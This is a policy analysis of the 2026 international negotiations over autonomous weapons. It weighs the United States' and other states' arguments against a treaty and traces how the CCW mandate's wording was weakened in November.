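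These are reasons to use target-recommendation software, which most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude, but they still bear on human control. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Manson says the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. If a person spent ten minutes checking each target, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would take 104 people. The real need is smaller because the military does not attack every target it processes. Still, careful checking needs more staff as the list grows, and one attraction of the software is that it needs fewer. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that when people and machines work together at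 such different speeds, the technology may end up driving the decisions, however strict the safeguards.

US doctrine may be moving the same way. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on the blog of the technology company SoftwareSeni, Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. In the post's description, the commander's role changes from starting strikes to supervising strikes that AI initiates, with possibly only seconds to veto them. This account is second-hand, and the doctrine's exact wording can't be checked because the Pentagon has not released the document (the last public edition dates from 2018). If the account is accurate, the human has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for some attacks, and Cooper's assurance about final decisions would mean only that a person could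 have vetoed the strike.

The argument from speed is strongest where the enemy sets the pace, but in most attacks the commander sets it. A rocket launcher may drive away minutes after firing, but a few minutes is enough for a person to look at an image and decide whether to attack. Some of the official enthusiasm for speed is about adopting AI quickly. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual US defence act, quotes the line "Speed wins" from a January 2026 memo by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, on the Pentagon's adoption of AI. In the same memo, Hegseth judged moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what their users intend.

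This reasoning is also partly circular. Machine-speed combat becomes likely when both sides field machines that fight each other, so a state that cites it as a reason to build them is helping to bring it about.

### Jamming cuts the link

Most drones need a continuous radio link to a pilot. CSIS calls this link the tether and says electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can sever it. When that happens, most drones crash or drift off course. Ukraine has felt this problem most acutely. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital technology, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step.

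Much of what Ukraine needs is already outside the proposed rules. A homing drone that loses its link after the operator marks a tank is not an autonomous weapon under US policy or the definition the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026.

Jamming can cover so much ground that a drone's operator never sees the target. An army might send the drone against a tank formation that a satellite or scout has already found, or guide it through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but limits its range. Neither method helps if the tanks have moved by the time the drone arrives. The remaining option is to program the drone to attack any tank it finds in the area, and a treaty would restrict that option.

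A treaty could allow some autonomous weapons while banning others. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has called for binding rules since 2021, would ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would limit the rest, for instance to attacking objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and for a set time. A drone that searches for and attacks tanks for twenty minutes over a stretch of front without civilians could meet all of these conditions. The ban would cover a drone that targets infantry, so a government at war would have to choose between the rule and a weapon it may badly want.

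Directive 3000.09 is stricter about lost links than the argument suggests is possible. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator. A jammed drone cannot get that input, so it must break off once it goes outside those limits.

### Machines replace soldiers and costly equipment

In November 2026 the officials setting up the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command described its mission as building cheap uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", according to the memo that Vincent obtained. The phrase means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen defeated armoured French knights, and compared the bows to mass-produced drones. South Korea's population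 of young men is shrinking, and its 2023 defence plan relies on AI and uncrewed systems partly to make up for the expected shortage of soldiers.

CSIS gives an example of the resources a crewed aircraft can require. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to bring home its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. A remotely piloted aircraft would have avoided the need for a rescue just as an autonomous one would. Most of the savings come from taking people out of the vehicle and building it cheaply, and neither requires the machine to choose its own targets.

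Autonomy reduces the number of operators needed for drone strikes. By CSIS's count, a strike with one first-person-view drone now takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that flies the drone and monitors the sensors could replace the pilot and the sensor operator. A rule that a person must select the target would keep only the commander, who could serve many drones. If each decision took 30 seconds, one commander could handle 20 drones in ten minutes, and 1,000 drones arriving in that time would need 50 commanders. That is a burden, and in a large enough swarm it might be decisive, but it is small compared with the 3,000 to 6,000 people needed to crew 1,000 drones today.

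The low cost of autonomous weapons gives the United States a reason to limit them as well as a reason to build them. States with expensive ships and aircraft have the most to lose from weapons that poorer enemies can buy in quantity. But a limit would be of little use if those enemies cheated.

### Autonomy can spare civilians

Trump's memorandum gives "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" as one benefit of military AI. The United States made this case in more detail in a 2018 working paper in Geneva. It argued that munitions can deactivate themselves if they miss, that software can warn a commander when civilians are near a target, and that a robot can hold its fire in a doubtful case because waiting puts no crew at risk. Israel has made similar arguments.

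The argument treats hitting the chosen target as the same thing as choosing the right target. NOTUS recounts that in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck a girls' school that it had listed as a military facility, reportedly because its data was out of date. A more accurate weapon would still have hit the school, so the case shows that precision does not protect against a mistaken target list. It is not evidence that machines choose targets worse than people do, since people were responsible for the strike.

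Governments have published little evidence on whether machines would choose better than people. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledges a serious case for autonomy, including its speed in handling information. The group objects that developers train these systems instead of programming them, so nobody can reliably predict what they will do in conditions unlike their training. This matters more in a city than in air defence, where little else in the sky resembles an incoming missile. A program trained to recognise tanks in open country may have had no examples of a bulldozer under a tarpaulin, and could mistake one for a tank.

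A strict treaty would still allow several of the American examples, because software that warns of civilians or calls off an attack does not select targets. A state could accept a ban on autonomous target selection and still require its weapons to be able to call off attacks automatically. The argument would count against a total ban if testing eventually shows that machines select targets with fewer errors than people in some settings. A rule could meet that objection by allowing exceptions when the government claiming the benefit provides such evidence.

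### Existing law and national reviews are enough

The United States, Russia, India and Türkiye see no gap that a treaty would fill. They reason that humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those nobody had thought of when states wrote it, that governments check new weapons against it before using them, and that commanders answer for what their forces do. In spring 2026 Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

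CNN, which reported the remark, added that the law holds commanders responsible but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain a military may use AI. An army can therefore obey the law while automating as much as its own lawyers and commanders accept. In January, Hegseth had told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Under the "any lawful use" policy, suppliers may add no limits of their own, so the content of the law matters a great deal.

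The duty to review new weapons is also less general than the argument implies. It comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, as a matter of policy. States that have joined do not have to publish what their reviews find. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the standards that Australia's partners have set for themselves. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and Britain "appropriate human oversight", and each government decides what is appropriate.

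Trump's case for speed is hard to reconcile with this argument. If America's rivals field autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, then existing law and national reviews are not restraining them. Defenders can reply that a government that ignores existing law would also ignore a new treaty, which may be true of some governments. But a specific rule would still make violations easier to identify, because "a person must select the target" is less open to dispute than the duty to avoid excessive civilian harm, which depends on facts that only the attacker may know.

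### How far one national policy restrains

Directive 3000.09 is a good test of whether national rules can substitute for a treaty, because it is public, detailed and more than a decade old. Under the 2023 version, three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They must confirm, among other things, that commanders can exercise judgment over the use of force, that the weapon operates within its limits of time and place, that testers have tried it under realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

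Whether a weapon is reviewed depends on how the military classifies it. If the army wants to update the homing drone from the valley to attack any tank it finds, the drone counts as autonomous and needs both reviews. If the army intends it to attack only a formation that an operator has chosen, it counts as semi-autonomous and needs neither. The exemption for supervised defensive weapons extends to those that protect other drones. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and it lets the deputy defence secretary waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

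These are real constraints on procedure, and few governments have published anything as specific. But Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. Even its goal of minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive has no such requirement, and it includes a process for approving weapons that select their own targets. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

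Outsiders cannot easily tell how the reviews work in practice. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress has gradually obtained more information. According to Basumallik and colleagues, recent defence acts require the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, report yearly until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of each waiver, with the reasons and expected duration. The Pentagon does not have to report again if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

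In the June memorandum Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year afterwards. The memorandum's main purpose is faster adoption, but it also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, so it did not dictate a weaker directive. A week later Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to ask Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes Gallego's warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he also thought Congress could usefully put the human role into law.

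The 90 days ended on 3 September, the day before the Group of Governmental Experts adopted its text in Geneva. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline or withheld the new version, and outsiders cannot tell which. That uncertainty is a serious weakness for a foreign government deciding whether to rely on American self-restraint, as is a president's ability to order, in a single paragraph, that the whole policy be rewritten.

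Some American legislators want something firmer. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, approved a draft defence act that would write much of the directive into law. Liang lists its requirements:

- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
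- The Pentagon must log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and backed a new command for it. The draft would also leave some gaps. It does not precisely define "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Basumallik and colleagues find that it does not deal directly with the waiver. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is looser, asking the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and leaving it more discretion. Congress had not settled the final act by early December.

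The Senate draft weakens the sixth argument, perhaps unintentionally. Senators who strongly favour military autonomy concluded that general law and Pentagon policy were not enough, and they wrote duties that resemble proposals made in Geneva. If the United States can accept these duties in its own statutes, its objection to a treaty must rest at least partly on accepting them internationally, where Congress could not repeal them alone and rivals might not keep them.

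### Definitions are premature, and a ban would harm civilian technology

In a 2017 paper, Russia argued that nobody could draw a clear line between civilian and military autonomy because both use the same technology. India and Türkiye have said that a ban is premature as long as states disagree about what it would cover. South Korea warned as early as 2015 that the talks should not hold back civilian robotics.

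The definition the Group agreed in September 2026 somewhat weakens the objection that autonomous weapons have no agreed definition, though Türkiye accepted it only as a description. The Pentagon has used a definition since 2012 and would struggle to decide which weapons to review without one. Any government that says national reviews are sufficient must be able to recognise an autonomous weapon when it reviews one.

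The definition is unstable. CSIS wants to extend the American one from drones and munitions to the software that commands them, since that software may soon decide what to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the definitions over rewriting them completely. Rounds expects any policy to be out of date within six months. A ministry can revise its directive every year, as Trump has ordered, but 128 states that decide by consensus cannot act that quickly. This is a good reason to put a treaty's technical detail in an annex that is easier to amend than the main text, but a weaker reason to have no treaty, because the technology will keep changing however long states wait to define it.

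A ban on letting weapons select human targets would not stop anyone from selling cameras, chips or navigation software for civilian use. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly forbids using toxic chemicals as weapons but lets the chemical industry make many of the same substances for other purposes. However, chemical plants are also subject to declarations and inspections. If states tried to verify a ban on autonomous weapons by monitoring AI chips, civilian firms would bear some of the burden. The objection that a ban would harm civilian technology therefore applies more to strict verification than to the ban itself.

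### China's narrow ban

China says it favours a ban, which sets it apart from the United States and Russia. What the ban would cover is another matter. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
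- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Most analysts read the paper as banning only weapons that have all five characteristics. An army would be unlikely to want such a weapon, because it could attack its own side and its owner could not call it off. Existing law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between targets. The Harpy would fall outside the ban because it attacks only radars and does not learn. So would a drone that hunted individual soldiers, if the operator could abort the attack or the manufacturer froze the software before delivery. When China first called for a ban in 2018, it proposed to prohibit only the use of such weapons, leaving states free to develop them.

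The paper's conditions for acceptable weapons are more demanding. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with humanitarian law. A drone that jamming has cut off from its operator fails the second condition, but if it attacks only tanks and does not learn, it is not in the unacceptable class either. Many of the weapons that armies now want fall into the wide gap between the two categories. Negotiators could test China's sincerity by asking it to make the conditions for acceptable weapons binding. Those conditions would restrict far more than the ban, including drones meant to finish an attack alone.

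### Public reasons and real ones

A government may give the reason that sounds best instead of the one it acted on. Outsiders who can't see its internal records have two kinds of indirect evidence about which reason it was.

One test of a stated objection is whether governments drop it once it has been met. Opponents said for years that treaty talks were premature without a definition of autonomous weapons. The Group agreed on one in September 2026, but in November some countries still objected to the word "negotiate". The lack of a definition was therefore probably not the only obstacle, although some of those countries may sincerely think the September wording is too loose to build on.

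The United States also gives different reasons to different audiences. In Geneva, it says that humanitarian law already provides the framework for governing autonomous weapons. At home, Trump writes of lasting advantage over adversaries, and the Pentagon writes of winning the cost exchange. The difference suggests that meeting the legal objections would not by itself change the American position. It does not prove bad faith, since diplomats at a legal conference naturally talk about law.

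The arguments also differ in how much they would justify if they were true. If rivals would cheat or stay out, or if existing law is sufficient, that supports having no new rules. If definitions are premature, that supports waiting. The arguments about speed, jamming, manpower and precision support only different rules, which would respectively exempt missile defence, permit homing drones, allow one commander for many weapons, and make exceptions where tests show that machines make fewer mistakes. A government whose real concern was one of those four would be expected to propose a draft exemption in Geneva. In 2023 the United States, Britain, South Korea and four other countries did submit draft articles, but these mostly spelled out what humanitarian law already requires. Russia has consistently argued that no new instrument is needed, whatever exemptions it might contain.

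## What happened in the negotiations

The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and against them in 2025 and 2026. The resolutions are not binding, but each government's vote is publicly recorded. In Geneva, a state can block a proposal in a closed meeting without leaving a public record of what it said. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament before the full Assembly votes on the same texts.

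| Year | Yes | No | Abstained | What the resolution asked for | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views by the Secretary-General | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all UN members | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation" | Russia, the United States and three others |
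| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States |

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the 2026 figures. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his newsletter follows the talks more closely than the news agencies do. Totals from the full Assembly differ slightly because some delegations miss one of the two votes. In 2024, the full Assembly passed the resolution by 166 votes to 3.

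The United States made the most important switch, in the first year of President Trump's second term. Israel and North Korea abstained in 2023 but have since voted no. India, by contrast, opposed the 2023 resolution but was not among the opponents in 2024 or 2026.

The resolutions became more demanding each year, and support hardly fell. But they all leave the legal form open, so a government that wants only guidelines can vote yes. That helps explain why 163 states backed the 2026 resolution while Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported binding rules or were open to them. Campaigners' totals depend heavily on which position they count. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 130 countries have signalled support for a new treaty. A stricter count, of states ready to negotiate on the draft then before the experts' group, was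 a little over 70.

The Assembly also votes on a separate resolution about military AI in general. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States supported it in 2024 but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing it in 2025. The 2025 text arranged a three-day exchange of views and a summary of the discussion, and did not restrict any weapon. The American delegation objected that this might be the start of "global governance", which suggests that by 2025 Washington was resisting international rule-making on AI in general, not only limits on particular weapons.

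### The summits and the Political Declaration

Governments that did not want a treaty could instead show restraint at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted since 2023. Each summit ended in a non-binding text that states could sign.

| Summit | States that signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Signed | Signed |
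| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Signed | Did not sign |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The United States and China declined to sign a joint pledge on AI warfare in Spain, according to Pandey (2026) in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories. Ukraine's signature is notable because it was fighting a war with drones at the time, though the declaration did not call for it to give up any weapons.

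The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI at the summit in The Hague. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* refers to the declaration's training and capacity-building work in the past tense and suggests that the REAIM summits take over some of that work. It also advises middle powers to continue even if the United States and China do not take part.

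In Geneva the United States says it prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, but it weakened that position in February 2026 by declining a voluntary text as well. It might still accept other guidelines, particularly ones it had drafted itself.

### September 2026: what came out of the experts' text

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the last year of the Group of Governmental Experts' mandate. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The number of countries taking this position passed 70 during one week in March 2026, when a group of African states joined, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

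By July the Group had a draft report with four paragraphs of prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) singled out these paragraphs for support in a working paper and urged states not to narrow the definition. The Group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September.

The Washington Post reconstructed the final day from documents and three people familiar with the talks. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays its account. In a closed session with the cameras off, American and Russian diplomats worked through the text for about 15 hours. Each delegation had some ten lawyers, nearly twice the staff of other delegations, and the smaller ones could not keep up. The two countries had three kinds of provision removed:

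- **Predictability and reliability:** weapons would have had to function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner.
- **Ethics:** users would have had to take ethical considerations into account.
- **Human review of targets:** people would have had to verify military targets identified by AI before striking them.

The requirement for human review would probably have constrained the United States most. It covered target-recommendation software as well as autonomous weapons, and American forces already use such software to process thousands of targets a day. Heavy use makes it harder to verify each target before a strike, and an international text would have made that verification a duty, so the United States had a clear military motive to resist the requirement.

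It is harder to see why the United States deleted "reliable", a standard it already applied to itself. Trump's June memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to check for much the same thing. The United States may have feared that foreign courts or critics would interpret the word differently, or that the elements would later become treaty law, which it could not rewrite alone. Neither government explained itself to the Post.

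The deletions were also less sudden than a report about one night suggests. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, participants in an informal consultation in January 2026 had already noticed that the chair's draft omitted agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. If the Post's sources are right, someone restored at least part of that language before September, and it was removed again during the last session.

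Supporters of a treaty still thought they could work with what was left. Three days after the session, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The mandate mattered more than the wording in September because the elements were a starting point, and negotiators with a proper mandate could have restored what the experts lost.

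### The proposals for a mandate

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol. An expert group would have had 25 days of meetings in 2027 to negotiate it and deliver a draft the same year. The proposal named no specific prohibitions, and negotiators would have had to build on the September elements.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, circulated a slower version, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended "discussions" over negotiations, and voluntary guidelines over a protocol.

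Before anyone could discuss Schialer's draft, Russia stopped two other meetings. On 12 and 13 November, the parties to the CCW's protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war failed to adopt their agendas. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day, and to be able to end it early if any of them spoke in a "politicised" way. Russia's target was the European Union, which takes part as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States, Britain and Panama objected to the conditions. When the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too.

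### How the text changed in November

Once the conference began substantive discussions, a clear majority supported a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. The table shows what happened to the central sentence of the mandate after that, as described by Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Stage | What the experts would do | What they would produce | What it would contain |
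|---|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol | Left to the negotiators |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or "instrument or instruments" | Mostly a clarification of existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Existing law spelled out, with further rules "where appropriate" |
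| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to be one, then simply an instrument | Binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | "Prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | Not specified |

Most of these steps were concessions that the majority made to bring in Russia and the United States. By two in the morning, the majority had given up the guarantee of a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the conference dropped both. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. A diplomat can say this truthfully or as a tactic, since a lack of instructions is a reason not to compromise.

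The loss of the word "protocol" in Geneva mattered more than the use of "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", because a group that has only to produce "an instrument" can fulfil its task with a set of guidelines. "Elaborate" sounds weaker than "negotiate", but it can still lead to a treaty when the mandate names one. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted the resulting treaty.

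The outcome is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, under which experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". They are now to produce the instrument itself by 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Jurist reports that Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described a "significant achievement" but said the glass might be half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners saw the outcome as an evasion. In Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

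The experts now have to write a complete text, which will make it harder for governments to avoid the details. But any party can still stop that text from becoming law, and it can wait until 2028 to do so without committing itself to anything in 2026.

### What the other military powers accepted

Reports disagree about how many states opposed a protocol. Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and reports that about 100 states support them (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Campaigners blame the result almost entirely on Russia and the United States. The extent of the opposition matters because, if every state that invests heavily in military autonomy had opposed a protocol, the simplest explanation of the result would be that states protect their investments.

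China, Pakistan, Ukraine, Britain, France and Germany are all CCW parties, and none of them blocked the final text. This is weak evidence of what else they would have accepted, because a state agrees to a consensus decision by staying silent, and once Russia had rejected "protocol", no other state needed to take a position on it. Iran has not joined the CCW, so it could neither accept nor block the decision.

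The rest of the record separates these countries somewhat.

- **Pakistan** has called for a ban since 2013, though it also buys armed drones. On the second day it told the conference that the decision on a mandate would make or break the convention's credibility.
- **France and Germany** would need binding rules to carry out the ban they proposed in 2022, but neither joined the seven sponsors in October.
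- **Britain and Ukraine** signed the declaration in A Coruña, which bound them to nothing.
- **China** stayed out in A Coruña. In 2025, it joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting that the definition keep the word "lethal", as SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports. A treaty limited to lethal weapons might not cover those built to injure people or destroy equipment.

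Neither they nor Iran voted against the 2026 resolution calling for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots says that some of the states ready to negotiate on the chair's draft have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. The coalition has an interest in stressing this, but the claim is consistent with the votes.

Investment alone does not make a government oppose negotiations. It is still unknown whether any of the large investors would accept a strict protocol. As long as Russia and the United States are certain to object, France or China can support negotiations without risking being bound by the result.

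### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 19 November, the fourth day of the Geneva conference, Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two had reached an understanding on military AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He referred to AI as "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for it.

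He described the understanding in two inconsistent ways. Under the broader version, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Under the narrower version, AI must not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major operation should start without a human being involved. Only the broader version would cover a single drone choosing a single tank, since one strike on one tank is hardly a major operation.

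"Involved" also sets a weak requirement. An officer who launches a loitering munition and then loses contact with it has been involved in the attack, and so has a commander who has a few seconds to veto a strike that software has begun. Even the broad version may therefore permit most of the weapons discussed in Geneva, depending on how the two governments read it.

Bessent mentioned no written text, no definition of "major", no means of checking compliance and no consequence for a breach. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its own published account of the meeting. That agreement concerned one identifiable decision, whereas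 the Shenzhen understanding is far broader and much less specific.

The voluntary assurance about human involvement that Trump apparently gave Xi is consistent with the American position in Geneva, where the United States told the CCW parties in the same week that it wanted voluntary norms. The United States seems willing to accept the principle in a vague, bilateral commitment that is easy to withdraw, but resists putting it in a precise, multilateral and legally binding rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put something in writing.

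### Military interest or the consensus rule

Campaigners usually give two explanations of November's result together, although they explain different things. One is that the leading military powers want to act without restrictions, and the other is that the consensus rule lets a few states overrule everyone else.

The minority won because the CCW works by consensus. Under majority voting, Schialer's protocol would very probably have had its mandate by the middle of the week. The consensus rule also let Russia obstruct the talks by disputing the agenda, since the CCW, unlike many international bodies, cannot settle such disputes by a vote. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus at the CCW has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

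The CCW's consensus rule cannot fully explain why states have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons, because the CCW has produced protocols under the same rule. States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 and to clear up explosive remnants of war in 2003. The major powers could have blocked both agreements but chose not to.

Military interest partly explains which states opposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel all make or field weapons with a good deal of autonomy, but so do China, South Korea and Türkiye, none of which voted against negotiations in 2026. Military interest also does not explain why the United States changed its position when it did. The Pentagon was already buying autonomous systems in large numbers under Biden, whose administration voted yes in 2023 and 2024. The government changed between the 2024 and 2025 votes, and the new administration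 had a different attitude to international rules on AI.

Russia's conduct also had causes unrelated to autonomous weapons. It used the same tactics against meetings on mines and old ordnance, in a dispute over what the EU may say about Ukraine. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes meetings before this dispute at which states prevented debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. It also reports that few delegations wanted to chair the 2026 conference, and the Eastern European group gave up its right to nominate a president.

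The evidence fits the view that military interest in autonomy makes governments wary of a treaty, and that their general attitude to international rules determines whether they refuse openly. Because the negotiations require consensus, a few refusals can decide the outcome. If so, a change of government in Washington could restore the American yes vote, but that would not be enough to secure a protocol while Russia objects.

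The rule also makes the negotiations harder to judge, because it hides the preferences of all but the most stubborn state. A government that privately opposes a protocol can vote for negotiations every autumn and leave the blocking to others. Only a process that could end in a treaty would show how many of the 163 states want one.

### Taking the talks elsewhere

People were already discussing leaving the CCW before November. In March the chair of the experts' group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Review Conference failed. On the eve of the conference Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process on the model of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. The Future of Life Institute wants states to go to "an assembly where their voices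 will be heard".

There is a close precedent for turning to the General Assembly, which decides by majority. In March 2013 a UN conference on the arms trade, working by consensus, failed to adopt a treaty because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

Britain, France and Germany joined the Arms Trade Treaty, and China, which had abstained in the vote on it, joined in 2020. Russia and India have stayed out. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Trump withdrew US support in 2019. The parallel with autonomous weapons is imperfect because the three states that blocked the arms trade treaty were fairly isolated, and the United States voted for it in the General Assembly, whereas the United States and Russia are the obstacle to a treaty on autonomous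 weapons.

Such a move would probably have enough votes. The 98 states in Stop Killer Robots' count are just over half of the UN's 193 members, and abstentions do not count against a resolution. But some of those states are open to a treaty only inside the CCW. Brazil had co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol, but in the last hours of the conference its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told delegates that they could not leave "with empty hands". His government evidently preferred a weak mandate in the CCW to none, and may not want to abandon it within months.

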